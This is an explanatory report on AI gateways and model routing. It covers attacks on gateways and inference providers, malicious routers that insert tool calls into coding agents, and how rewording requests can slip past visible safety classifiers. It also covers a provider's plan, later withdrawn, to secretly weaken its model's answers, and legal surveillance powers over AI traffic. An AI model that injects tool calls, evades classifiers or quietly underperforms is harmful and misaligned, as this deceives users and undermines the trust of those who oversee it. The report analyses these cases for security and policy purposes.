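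Amazon's findings confirm that criminals consider gateways worth attacking for their keys, but the findings show little about how often the attacks succeeded, because the evidence comes from decoys rather than victims. The attackers also carelessly sent their agents' requests through servers they did not control. Those requests included the agents' recent history, so Amazon could see what the attackers were doing.

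The Athens intruders went to great trouble to listen to about 100 chosen phones, whereas most of the attackers on these decoys would have settled for any unlocked machine. A spy who wanted a particular company's traffic would have no reason to attack a random decoy, so decoys are poor at detecting the kind of targeted spying seen in the wiretap cases.

### Reading prompts behind OpenRouter

The best evidence that intruders read AI traffic comes from an experiment that put bait in prompts. From July to November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake AWS keys that led to an empty account. If anyone opened the address or tried the keys, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

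*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three companies that run models for others. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them. Besides the intruders, resellers between the customer and the model had also read prompts, and some prompts had reached companies that should never have seen them.

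Some of the prompts were sent with a "zero data retention" setting, which means that the company running the model should not routinely store them. The setting made little difference, because an attacker who is already inside can copy the prompt when it arrives, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. It also works only if every company along the route chooses to honour it.

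The reseller OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It also told customers who might be affected. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, and that it said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

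The case counts against gateways because customers who reached models through OpenRouter depended on providers that many of them had probably never heard of. But OpenRouter could also cut off the bad providers for everyone at once, and it is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing the rest. Customers dealing with each provider separately would have had to discover the problem on their own. Dragos's figures don't measure the share of all AI traffic that is stolen, because the method could not detect someone who read the traffic but never touched the bait.

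### Which harms have happened in practice

| Harm | Seen in practice | Seen only in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | LiteLLM's poisoned releases carried a credential stealer; people used bait that had passed through 17 routers | Taking over a gateway owner's cloud account by the route that Wiz described |
| Read traffic | Intruders and resellers read Dragos's prompts; strangers' coding sessions passed through decoy relays in readable form | Reading a company's traffic after breaking into its LiteLLM gateway |
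| Altered agent actions | Nine routers on offer to the public returned malicious tool calls | Four popular coding agents carrying out inserted calls in Fu and colleagues' replays |

The first two harms overlap, because using a credential from a message requires reading the message first. The 17 routers are therefore also evidence of reading, even if the reader was a program that only searched for keys.

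The nine routers that tampered with agents' actions were real services, but the agents that received the malicious calls belonged to the researchers. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues identify an ordinary user whose agent ran such a call. Such users probably exist, since the routers were open to other customers and most people whose sessions reached the decoys had turned off approval.

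The evidence is also uneven because some of the three harms are easier to detect than others. A thief usually has to use a stolen key to profit from it, and the owner may notice that use in a bill or an access log. Reading traffic leaves no trace unless someone has planted bait. An altered tool call stays in the agent's history but looks like the model's own work, so a developer who finds it may conclude that the model made a mistake.

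## Rerouting requests, openly and in secret

The malicious routers that Liu and colleagues found changed replies in order to harm the people receiving them. AI providers also interfere with some requests as they arrive, for reasons the providers consider protective. Usually they pass the request to another model and tell the user. But in June 2026, Anthropic released a model designed to give some users weaker answers without telling them. The company dropped the secrecy within two days.

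### What counts as rerouting

From the user's side, rerouting to another model can look much like three other practices:

| Practice | Which model answers | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | A different one | Another model's answer, often a less capable one |
| Refusing | None | An error or an explanation |
| Balancing load | The chosen one, on another server or through another account | The same quality, perhaps at a different speed |
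| Deliberate weakening | The chosen one, after the provider has altered its input or its workings | A worse answer under the right model's name |

A user can detect rerouting if the reply carries the true name of the model that wrote it. Deliberately weakening a model's answer leaves the name correct, so a user could detect it only from the answer's quality, which varies anyway.

Rerouting for safety starts with a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores how likely each request is to belong to a restricted category. If the score crosses a threshold, the provider's software sends the request to another model, which answers instead. The provider decides whether to tell the user. A lower threshold reroutes more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The classifier has to read every request, even if very few are rerouted.

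### Claude Fable 5's visible fallbacks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model yet for the general public, on 9 June 2026. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, when Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) triggered the same "fallback". Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

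Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad, and at first they caught most questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being downgraded to Opus. Anthropic reasoned that a narrower biology filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and that an answer from Opus was much better than a refusal.

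With the launch, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that arrived through other companies' platforms. One purpose was to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and to log every time a person looked at it.

### What the hidden measure did

The system card, a 319-page document on the model's testing and safety, described a further restriction on page 13. It covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic later replaced this passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original wording. The safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Anthropic would instead make Fable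 less effective through methods such as:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives;
- steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal calculations while it is producing a reply;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

The passage did not specify which method would apply to which request. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi quotes a further assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

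The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first safeguard "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both wrongly described the safeguard as a quiet switch to a lesser model.

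The hidden measure therefore deliberately weakened Fable 5's replies instead of rerouting requests to another model. A developer who logged the name of the model behind every reply would have correctly seen "Fable 5" each time and could not have detected the weakening from that log.

### The objections and the reversal

Critics learned of the measure from Anthropic's own document. They were attacking it on social media within hours of the launch, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Many felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or admit that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Others worried that if Fable quietly underperformed on some of the questions academics use to test models, the academics would publish wrong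 measurements and have no way of knowing.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the policy would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

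Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and developers connecting their own software would get a refusal with a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company published a revised system card on 11 June.

Anthropic still restricts the use of its models for frontier AI development, though no longer in secret. It says that unrestricted use could speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards. It also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Howard proposed instead that the leading lab be barred from using its own best model for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. That might slow the frontier, but it would not address Anthropic's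 stated worry that careless developers will catch up. The trouble with Anthropic's position is that a company would restrict much the same requests whether it was trying to protect the world or its market. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that the motive may be partly competitive and still considers it legitimate, but calls the original secrecy a serious mistake.

### The case for keeping a safeguard secret

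Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

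If a notice appears whenever the classifier fires, a rival lab seeking help with its training system can reword its request until the notice stops, then reuse that wording. To prevent this, the provider has to broaden the filter to cover likely rewordings, which also flags more innocent users. Without a notice, the lab has to judge from the answer alone whether the filter fired, which takes expertise and many attempts. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, which is consistent with this argument.

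But Anthropic was already using visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared far worse consequences and expected determined attackers. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards in all cases), though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Visible safeguards were evidently possible, but secrecy saved Anthropic time.

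Secrecy also hides the classifier's mistakes from the people best placed to report them. A student whose harmless question about training a small model triggered the filter would have received a poor answer and probably blamed Fable or the question. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim of very few false positives.

The damage to trust would also have spread beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone who got a disappointing answer about machine learning had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Goldman notes that developers had already complained that year about unannounced changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse.

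Anthropic gave up some of the advantage of secrecy by disclosing the policy, since a rival lab that read the system card would know to check Fable's work against another model's. A provider that disclosed nothing would keep the full advantage, but its users would have even less chance of finding out about the safeguard, and outsiders would be least able to hold the provider to account.

### OpenAI's switches between models

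In 2025, OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT conversations to another model mid-chat. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system could move it to a model designed to handle them with extra care. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. But users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask, and they could not turn the switching off. The aim was to protect the person in the conversation, whereas Anthropic's fallbacks were meant to withhold abilities from someone who might misuse them.

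In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that automated monitors for suspicious activity might affect legitimate developers while OpenAI adjusted the monitors. OpenAI rerouted flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, at first without notifying some users. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer said that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The discussion also includes a complaint that the rerouting had returned even for someone who had verified their identity with OpenAI.

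A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's plan to notify rerouted users. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide to the system, reports that the notices existed by the end of April. The February rerouting was in effect secret, but customers could quickly discover it by checking the logs for the true model name, a clue that Anthropic's hidden measure would not have left.

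Vaughan collected reports from developers whom the classifier had apparently flagged by mistake. One was tidying the user interface of their own program, and another was entering a machine-learning competition. Code that handles logins, cookies or network traffic was especially likely to trigger the classifier, because it resembles code for stealing passwords or scanning networks. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all requests from an account until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired.

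### Why most rerouted requests can be harmless

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Rerouted | Not rerouted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
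| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 rerouted requests, or 8.7%, are harmful. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, the harmful share of rerouted requests is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With these invented numbers, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half of the rerouted requests to be harmful. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the original classifier would reroute about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one.

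A flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. Repeated flags add less than they seem to, because someone who writes login software all day will keep triggering the classifier for the same innocent reason. This is a bigger problem for account-wide penalties like OpenAI's than for rerouting a single request, since a wrongly flagged user who is rerouted still gets an answer. Whether rerouting is worthwhile depends on how much worse the second model is and how much harm the 950 requests could do. Rerouting also protects nobody if the second model is just as willing and able to help with the harmful requests.

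Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that later changes to the classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more dangerous requests through. A classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones can reduce false positives without letting more dangerous requests through.

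If the same improvement cut the example's 9,990 false flags by 85% and the classifier still caught 950 harmful requests, about 39% of the rerouted requests would be harmful, up from 8.7%. Anthropic's figure is harder to interpret because it counts all biology fallbacks, not just mistaken ones. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate for missed requests.

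Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly stay with Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model (by then Opus 5), so professional biologists gained little. As a safety margin, Anthropic also disallows requests that are very probably harmless but too close to dangerous ones. It illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Early requests from a project like that could look much like requests from someone planning a poisoning.

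### An agent halfway through a task

In a chat, a wrong flag usually spoils one answer. An agent may send dozens of requests for a single task, each building on the ones before. With a 1% false-positive rate, an agent making 50 harmless requests would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag if the requests were independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Fewer tasks would be affected in practice, because the agent usually resends the earlier conversation with each request, so the requests are not independent. For the same reason, a task that is flagged once would tend to be flagged again. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, warn that resubmitting a blocked request to Fable only triggers another block, since the offending text is still in the history.

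What happens next depends on how the developer has connected the agent. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus automatically. A developer using the API gets a refusal by default, so an agent that isn't built to handle one may stop with its work half done. The developer can ask for automatic fallback, but has to do so in every request. Bricken and colleagues point out that developers can easily overlook the code that retries a request or returns a tool's result.

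If the fallback works, the agent continues with a different model, which works from a plan it did not make. Later turns in that conversation go straight to Opus with no marker of the switch, although the usage record still shows which model answered. When several agents share a job, only the flagged one switches. A developer who doesn't check the usage records might not realise that Opus wrote one component of a program otherwise written by Fable.

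A classifier can also fire while the model is still writing. Fable may have produced only half of a tool call, which the agent's software must discard because it cannot read incomplete instructions. But commands the agent ran earlier have already taken effect. An agent interrupted after deleting an old database table but before creating the new one could leave the project in a worse state than if it had never started.

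Fallbacks seem to reduce performance only modestly on the average task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, Anthropic reports 84.3 for Fable with its safeguards and fallbacks, 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fable scored 80 and Mythos 80.3. But the losses are concentrated in certain kinds of work, which average scores don't show. One example is security testing, where the classifier may fire throughout a task.

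Secretly weakening a model's output would be worse for an agent than openly switching models. An agent building a training system might save slightly inferior code, run it, and base its next decisions on the poor results. The developer could spend weeks pursuing the wrong explanation, or abandon a good idea because the experiment seemed to have failed. An open refusal would at least let the developer assign the work to another model.

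Even when a provider discloses that it has switched models, the user finds out only if every intermediary passes the notice on. At Fable's launch, Anthropic's automatic fallback did not work on the Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry platforms, so the customer's software had to handle refusals. A gateway could retry a refused request on another model and return the answer without mentioning the change. Its operator might only want to keep the agent running, but the user would be no better informed than OpenAI's customers were in February.

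A gateway can also cause one user's flagged activity to affect many others. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off access to its most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer attaches a separate identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can restrict only the flagged user, but without those identifiers it may suspend the whole organisation. If a company's gateway sends everyone's requests through one account, one employee testing a login page could therefore cause all the company's agents to stop mid-task.

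## Who can decide how a gateway is used

Even when a company runs its own gateway, others can override its control. The provider that the gateway connects to can suspend the company's account, a supplier can change the gateway's software through an update, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. Control over a gateway can be technical, contractual or legal. Technical control is the ability to change the gateway's code or read its traffic. Contractual control is the ability to set the rules for its customers, such as how long the operator keeps their prompts. Legal control is the power to order the operator to act.

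| Location | Technical control | Contractual control | Legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's machine | The user and the software's supplier | The supplier's licence and the provider's terms | Courts where the user lives, usually through a search of the machine |
| The employer's network | IT staff and the software's supplier | The employer, within the provider's terms | Courts and regulators where the employer operates |
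| A reseller of many models | The reseller | The reseller, within each provider's terms | Authorities wherever the reseller does business |
| A cloud platform | The cloud company | The cloud company and the model's provider | Authorities in each country where the cloud company operates |
| The provider's own front door | The provider | The provider | Authorities in each country where the provider operates |

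The model's provider has some contractual control wherever the gateway is located, unless the operator runs an open-weight model itself. For example, Anthropic's rule that it would keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days also covered requests from other companies' platforms, so customers could not avoid it by buying access elsewhere.

Contracts do not override court orders, so a reseller that promises to delete prompts after a day has to keep them if a court tells it to. A service's design does limit what an order can obtain, because the operator can hand over only what it has or can collect. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the example of Signal, an encrypted messaging service that received a grand jury subpoena in October. Signal supplied only the account's creation time and the date it last connected, whereas a gateway that logs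 its traffic could supply every prompt.

Legal control depends more on the operator's location than on the user's. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. A German firm that sends its agents' requests through an American reseller therefore makes those requests available to American investigators as well as German ones.

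### Stored prompts and live traffic in the United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most official demands for stored messages. It covers services for sending messages and "remote computing services", which offer storage or processing to the public. A service that answers prompts fits the second description fairly well, although Congress was thinking of companies that processed other firms' data on mainframes.

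Investigators usually get a search warrant for the contents of messages. The Act allows weaker orders for some older material, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers have since insisted on one. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a customer's name and means of payment. Investigators can also make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for an order.

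The Act protects some AI users less than others. An employer's gateway does not serve the public, so it probably isn't a remote computing service, and investigators might get the employer's stored prompts with an ordinary subpoena. The rules for remote computing are also written for companies that look at customers' data only to store or process it, so a provider that is allowed to train its models on customers' chats could fall outside them.

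Investigators who want to intercept traffic as it passes need an order under the 1968 wiretap law, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986. A judge must find probable cause and conclude that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. The order can require help from a communications provider, "landlord, custodian, or other person", a list broad enough to include almost any gateway operator.

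A 2003 case suggests one limit on that help. The FBI had used a car's built-in assistance system to listen to the people inside. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that the company behind the system was the kind of business a judge could order to help. But it ruled against the FBI because the tap had stopped the system from providing its normal service, including emergency calls. By the same reasoning, a judge could order a gateway's operator to copy an agent's traffic, but not in a way that stopped the agent from working.

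The wiretap law authorises acquiring the contents of messages, not changing them. It gives investigators no clear power to have a gateway rewrite a tool call so that a suspect's agent does something else. Investigators might try the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to issue the orders they need. In 2016 the FBI used it to obtain an order that Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, which left open how much engineering a court can demand.

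### Why CALEA does not cover AI services

CALEA's requirement to build in wiretapping capability does not currently apply to AI services themselves, because they fall within its exemption for information services and the FCC's 2005 extension did not cover them. If an AI assistant makes phone calls, the phone service carrying them may have CALEA duties. To apply CALEA to gateways in general, the FCC would have to argue that they replace a substantial part of local telephone service, which is much less plausible than it was for broadband.

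The exemption makes less difference than it would for a phone company, because an ordinary gateway can already pick out one user's messages and read them. Investigators with a valid order can ask to use that ability even though no law required the operator to build it.

### Section 702 and "access to equipment"

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approved the general procedures once a year but did not approve individual targets. According to the anoni.net community, officials estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

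Only an "electronic communication service provider" had to help with surveillance under Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, the term originally covered phone companies, providers of electronic communication and remote computing services, and other communication providers with access to messages. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, but exempted public accommodations, homes, community facilities and food service establishments.

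The change followed a secret court case. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told Congress that an intelligence court had ruled that the old definition did not cover a certain type of company, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing. The type was classified, so the drafters used vague wording to conceal it. Goitein (2026) argues that the new definition covers grocery shops, barbers, gyms and office landlords. ZwillGen, a law firm, also criticised the amendment for covering companies that have access to equipment even if they do not provide a communication service.

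For AI, the change matters most to employers. A provider or reseller could probably have received a directive under the old definition, as a remote computing service. An accounting firm that runs a gateway for its own staff does not sell remote computing, but it provides a service and has access to equipment that transmits and stores messages. The government could not lawfully target the firm's American employees, but it could target a client or colleague abroad whose messages the firm's agents handle.

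Goitein also warns that many ordinary businesses cannot separate one person's messages from the rest, so they might have to give the NSA access to the equipment itself. The agency would then be trusted to keep only its targets' messages. This is less of a problem for a gateway that gives each user a separate credential than for one where a whole office shares a key.

The Senate Intelligence Committee described the change as a technical fix. In the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record, the committee said that Congress intended the new definition only for the type of company in the court case, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to report to Congress every six months on its use of the definition. Goitein replies that the promise of narrow use does not bind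 later administrations. A court might give the committee's statement some weight, but the enacted text is much broader.

Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* reproduces a proposed amendment that would have written the narrow reading into law. The amendment apparently never passed, despite the headline. Congress was still considering a bill to narrow the definition in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

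The whole section, including the 2024 definition, expired on 12 June 2026. But existing orders and directives remain in force until their own end dates, and a company that defies one can still face contempt proceedings. The court reportedly approved a final year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

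Congress may restore the power before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office. Supporters have considered attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. The new Democratic majority would be more likely to reform the power, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). As of 18 November, the renewal was still undecided.

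### Britain's notices and the Apple dispute

Britain can go further than CALEA by secretly ordering a particular company to be able to help with surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice to a telecommunications operator. The notice can require the operator to be able to remove encryption that it applied. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice, and officials need separate authority, such as a warrant, to obtain anyone's data. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission.

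In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had given Apple a notice requiring it to maintain access to customers' encrypted cloud data. That February, Apple stopped offering new British customers Advanced Data Protection, an option that encrypts most of a user's cloud storage so that even Apple cannot read it. Apple also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

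In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal's judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounts that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and that Apple brought a second in July 2026. The judgment also quotes a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden the company to discuss the details further with Congress.

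On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the parties could publicly confirm that Apple had received a notice. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026) reports that the judges inferred that the government had authorised press briefings about the notice it refused to acknowledge. The notice's contents are still secret.

A full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges can decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. One is about whether a notice can apply to interception outside Britain, and the other is about whether the government can use notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

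The second argument could matter a great deal to AI gateways. The Act's definition of telecommunications services includes services that help create, manage or store communications, so it may well cover a gateway. An operator might want to redesign its gateway so that its own staff cannot read the traffic. If Apple loses, the Home Office could try to block that change, and customers might never learn that it had tried.

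### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada may soon have new powers under Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, which the House of Commons passed on 18 June 2026. The bill would let police compel a company to identify a subscriber on "reasonable grounds to suspect". Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) reports that the House put the bill through committee, report stage and third reading in one day, and gave the committee 30 minutes to review the bill's clauses.

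Bill C-22 also provides for companies to retain metadata, for up to six months in the Commons version, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). On an AI gateway, metadata could include who used which model, when and how heavily. A Senate committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to data that companies already collect. However, it added a requirement that measures be "necessary and proportionate" and tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability, according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

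The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December and returned it to the Commons, so it was not yet law. On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed barring the government from using the bill's second part to make companies decrypt information or weaken its protection. The Senate rejected this safeguard by 49 to 13. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, criticises the bill's supporters for inconsistently calling the safeguard both unnecessary and harmful to lawful access. If the bill already ruled out such demands, it is hard to see how the safeguard would have reduced access.

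### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Private litigants, like governments, can have a company's records opened. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted evidence that people had used ChatGPT to get their articles, and worried that OpenAI was deleting it. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete.

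OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order suspended this for most ChatGPT users and for businesses using the ordinary API. It did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI kept no logs of their requests. Wang clarified later that month that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise either. A reseller that forwarded requests through the ordinary API could delete its own copies but could not make OpenAI do the same.

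OpenAI objected and lost, and a user who tried to intervene called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang disagreed, reasoning that a private company was keeping its own data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, except for some accounts, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

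The court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats and later to disclose a sample of them. The preservation order affected the chats of a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, even though nobody ordered OpenAI to watch a particular person.

### The NSA's request about cryptography

Governments can also influence AI companies without issuing an order. On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' models had made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials feared China might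 steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every lab agreed to pause.

*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) uses "told" in its headline, but the original report described a request. No published account identifies a law that would have required the companies to comply. A company that depends on the government for contracts or favourable rules may still find a request hard to refuse.

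OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that unreleased models had found the weaknesses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They said they would not publish their methods. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause.

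No public evidence shows that the NSA ordered or requested those safeguards. Both companies already restricted help with hacking and had their own reasons to add more restrictions. The reported request concerned the labs' research rather than customers' traffic, so it is not a known case of a government forcing a provider to use its gateway. However, if a government wanted a provider to block a subject for everyone, the provider could easily use the classifiers that already refuse or reroute requests, and customers would see the same refusal whoever had asked for it.

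### Whether a lawful order counts as capture

The broad definition of capture includes all compelled use. This makes sense for someone designing a gateway, because a thief can use the same interception capability that a court uses. But it puts a judge-approved tap on a kidnapper in the same category as the secret taps on the Greek prime minister, and many people would object to that.

Supporters of lawful access argue that the system is working as intended when investigators get accountable access under law. A democratic legislature has decided when investigators may read private messages, an independent judge has checked their reasons, and the company can object. People do not expect a bank or a phone company to ignore a warrant, and on this view evidence held by an AI company should not be out of reach either. Prompts can be strong evidence because an agent's history may show what a suspect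 asked for and what the agent then did. Supporters of section 702 also point to its results more broadly. According to the anoni.net community, the US government says section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

The opposing view is based on what users agreed to. An employee may accept a gateway because it catches leaked passwords and runaway agents. If investigators later use its logs to study that employee's opinions or contacts, they are using the gateway for a purpose the employee never accepted. Agreeing to terms that include a line about complying with the law is weak consent, particularly when the employer made the gateway compulsory. People whose records an agent opened may never have seen any terms.

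Data collected under a lawful power can also be put to wider use later. Section 702 allowed the targeting only of foreigners abroad, but the FBI searched the results for Americans' messages without a warrant. The intelligence court has accepted this practice, while a federal district judge found the searches in one case unconstitutional. The reported number of searches fell to 5,518 in 2024, which supporters can fairly cite as evidence that tighter rules work. But Goitein points out that the FBI did not count searches made with a filtering tool that also let agents find Americans' messages.

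Both views can be right about the same order, because an order can be legal and still change the gateway's purpose. How closely the order resembles capture depends on who approves it, how many people it affects and whether they can find out about it.

| Measure | Who approves it | Whose data or work it affects | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretap order | A judge, for each order | A target and the people in contact with that target | The target normally gets notice afterwards, and the courts publish yearly totals |
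| Section 702 directive | A court approves yearly procedures, not each target | Foreign targets and anyone in contact with them | Estimated totals, but rarely who the targets are |
| British capability notice | The Home Secretary and a judicial commissioner | Possibly every user of a service | Nothing, unless the government or a tribunal allows it |
| ChatGPT log order | A court, in public | Most ChatGPT users and many API customers | The order and the arguments about it |
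| NSA cryptography request | No court, as far as anyone has reported | The labs' researchers | What journalists and the companies disclose |

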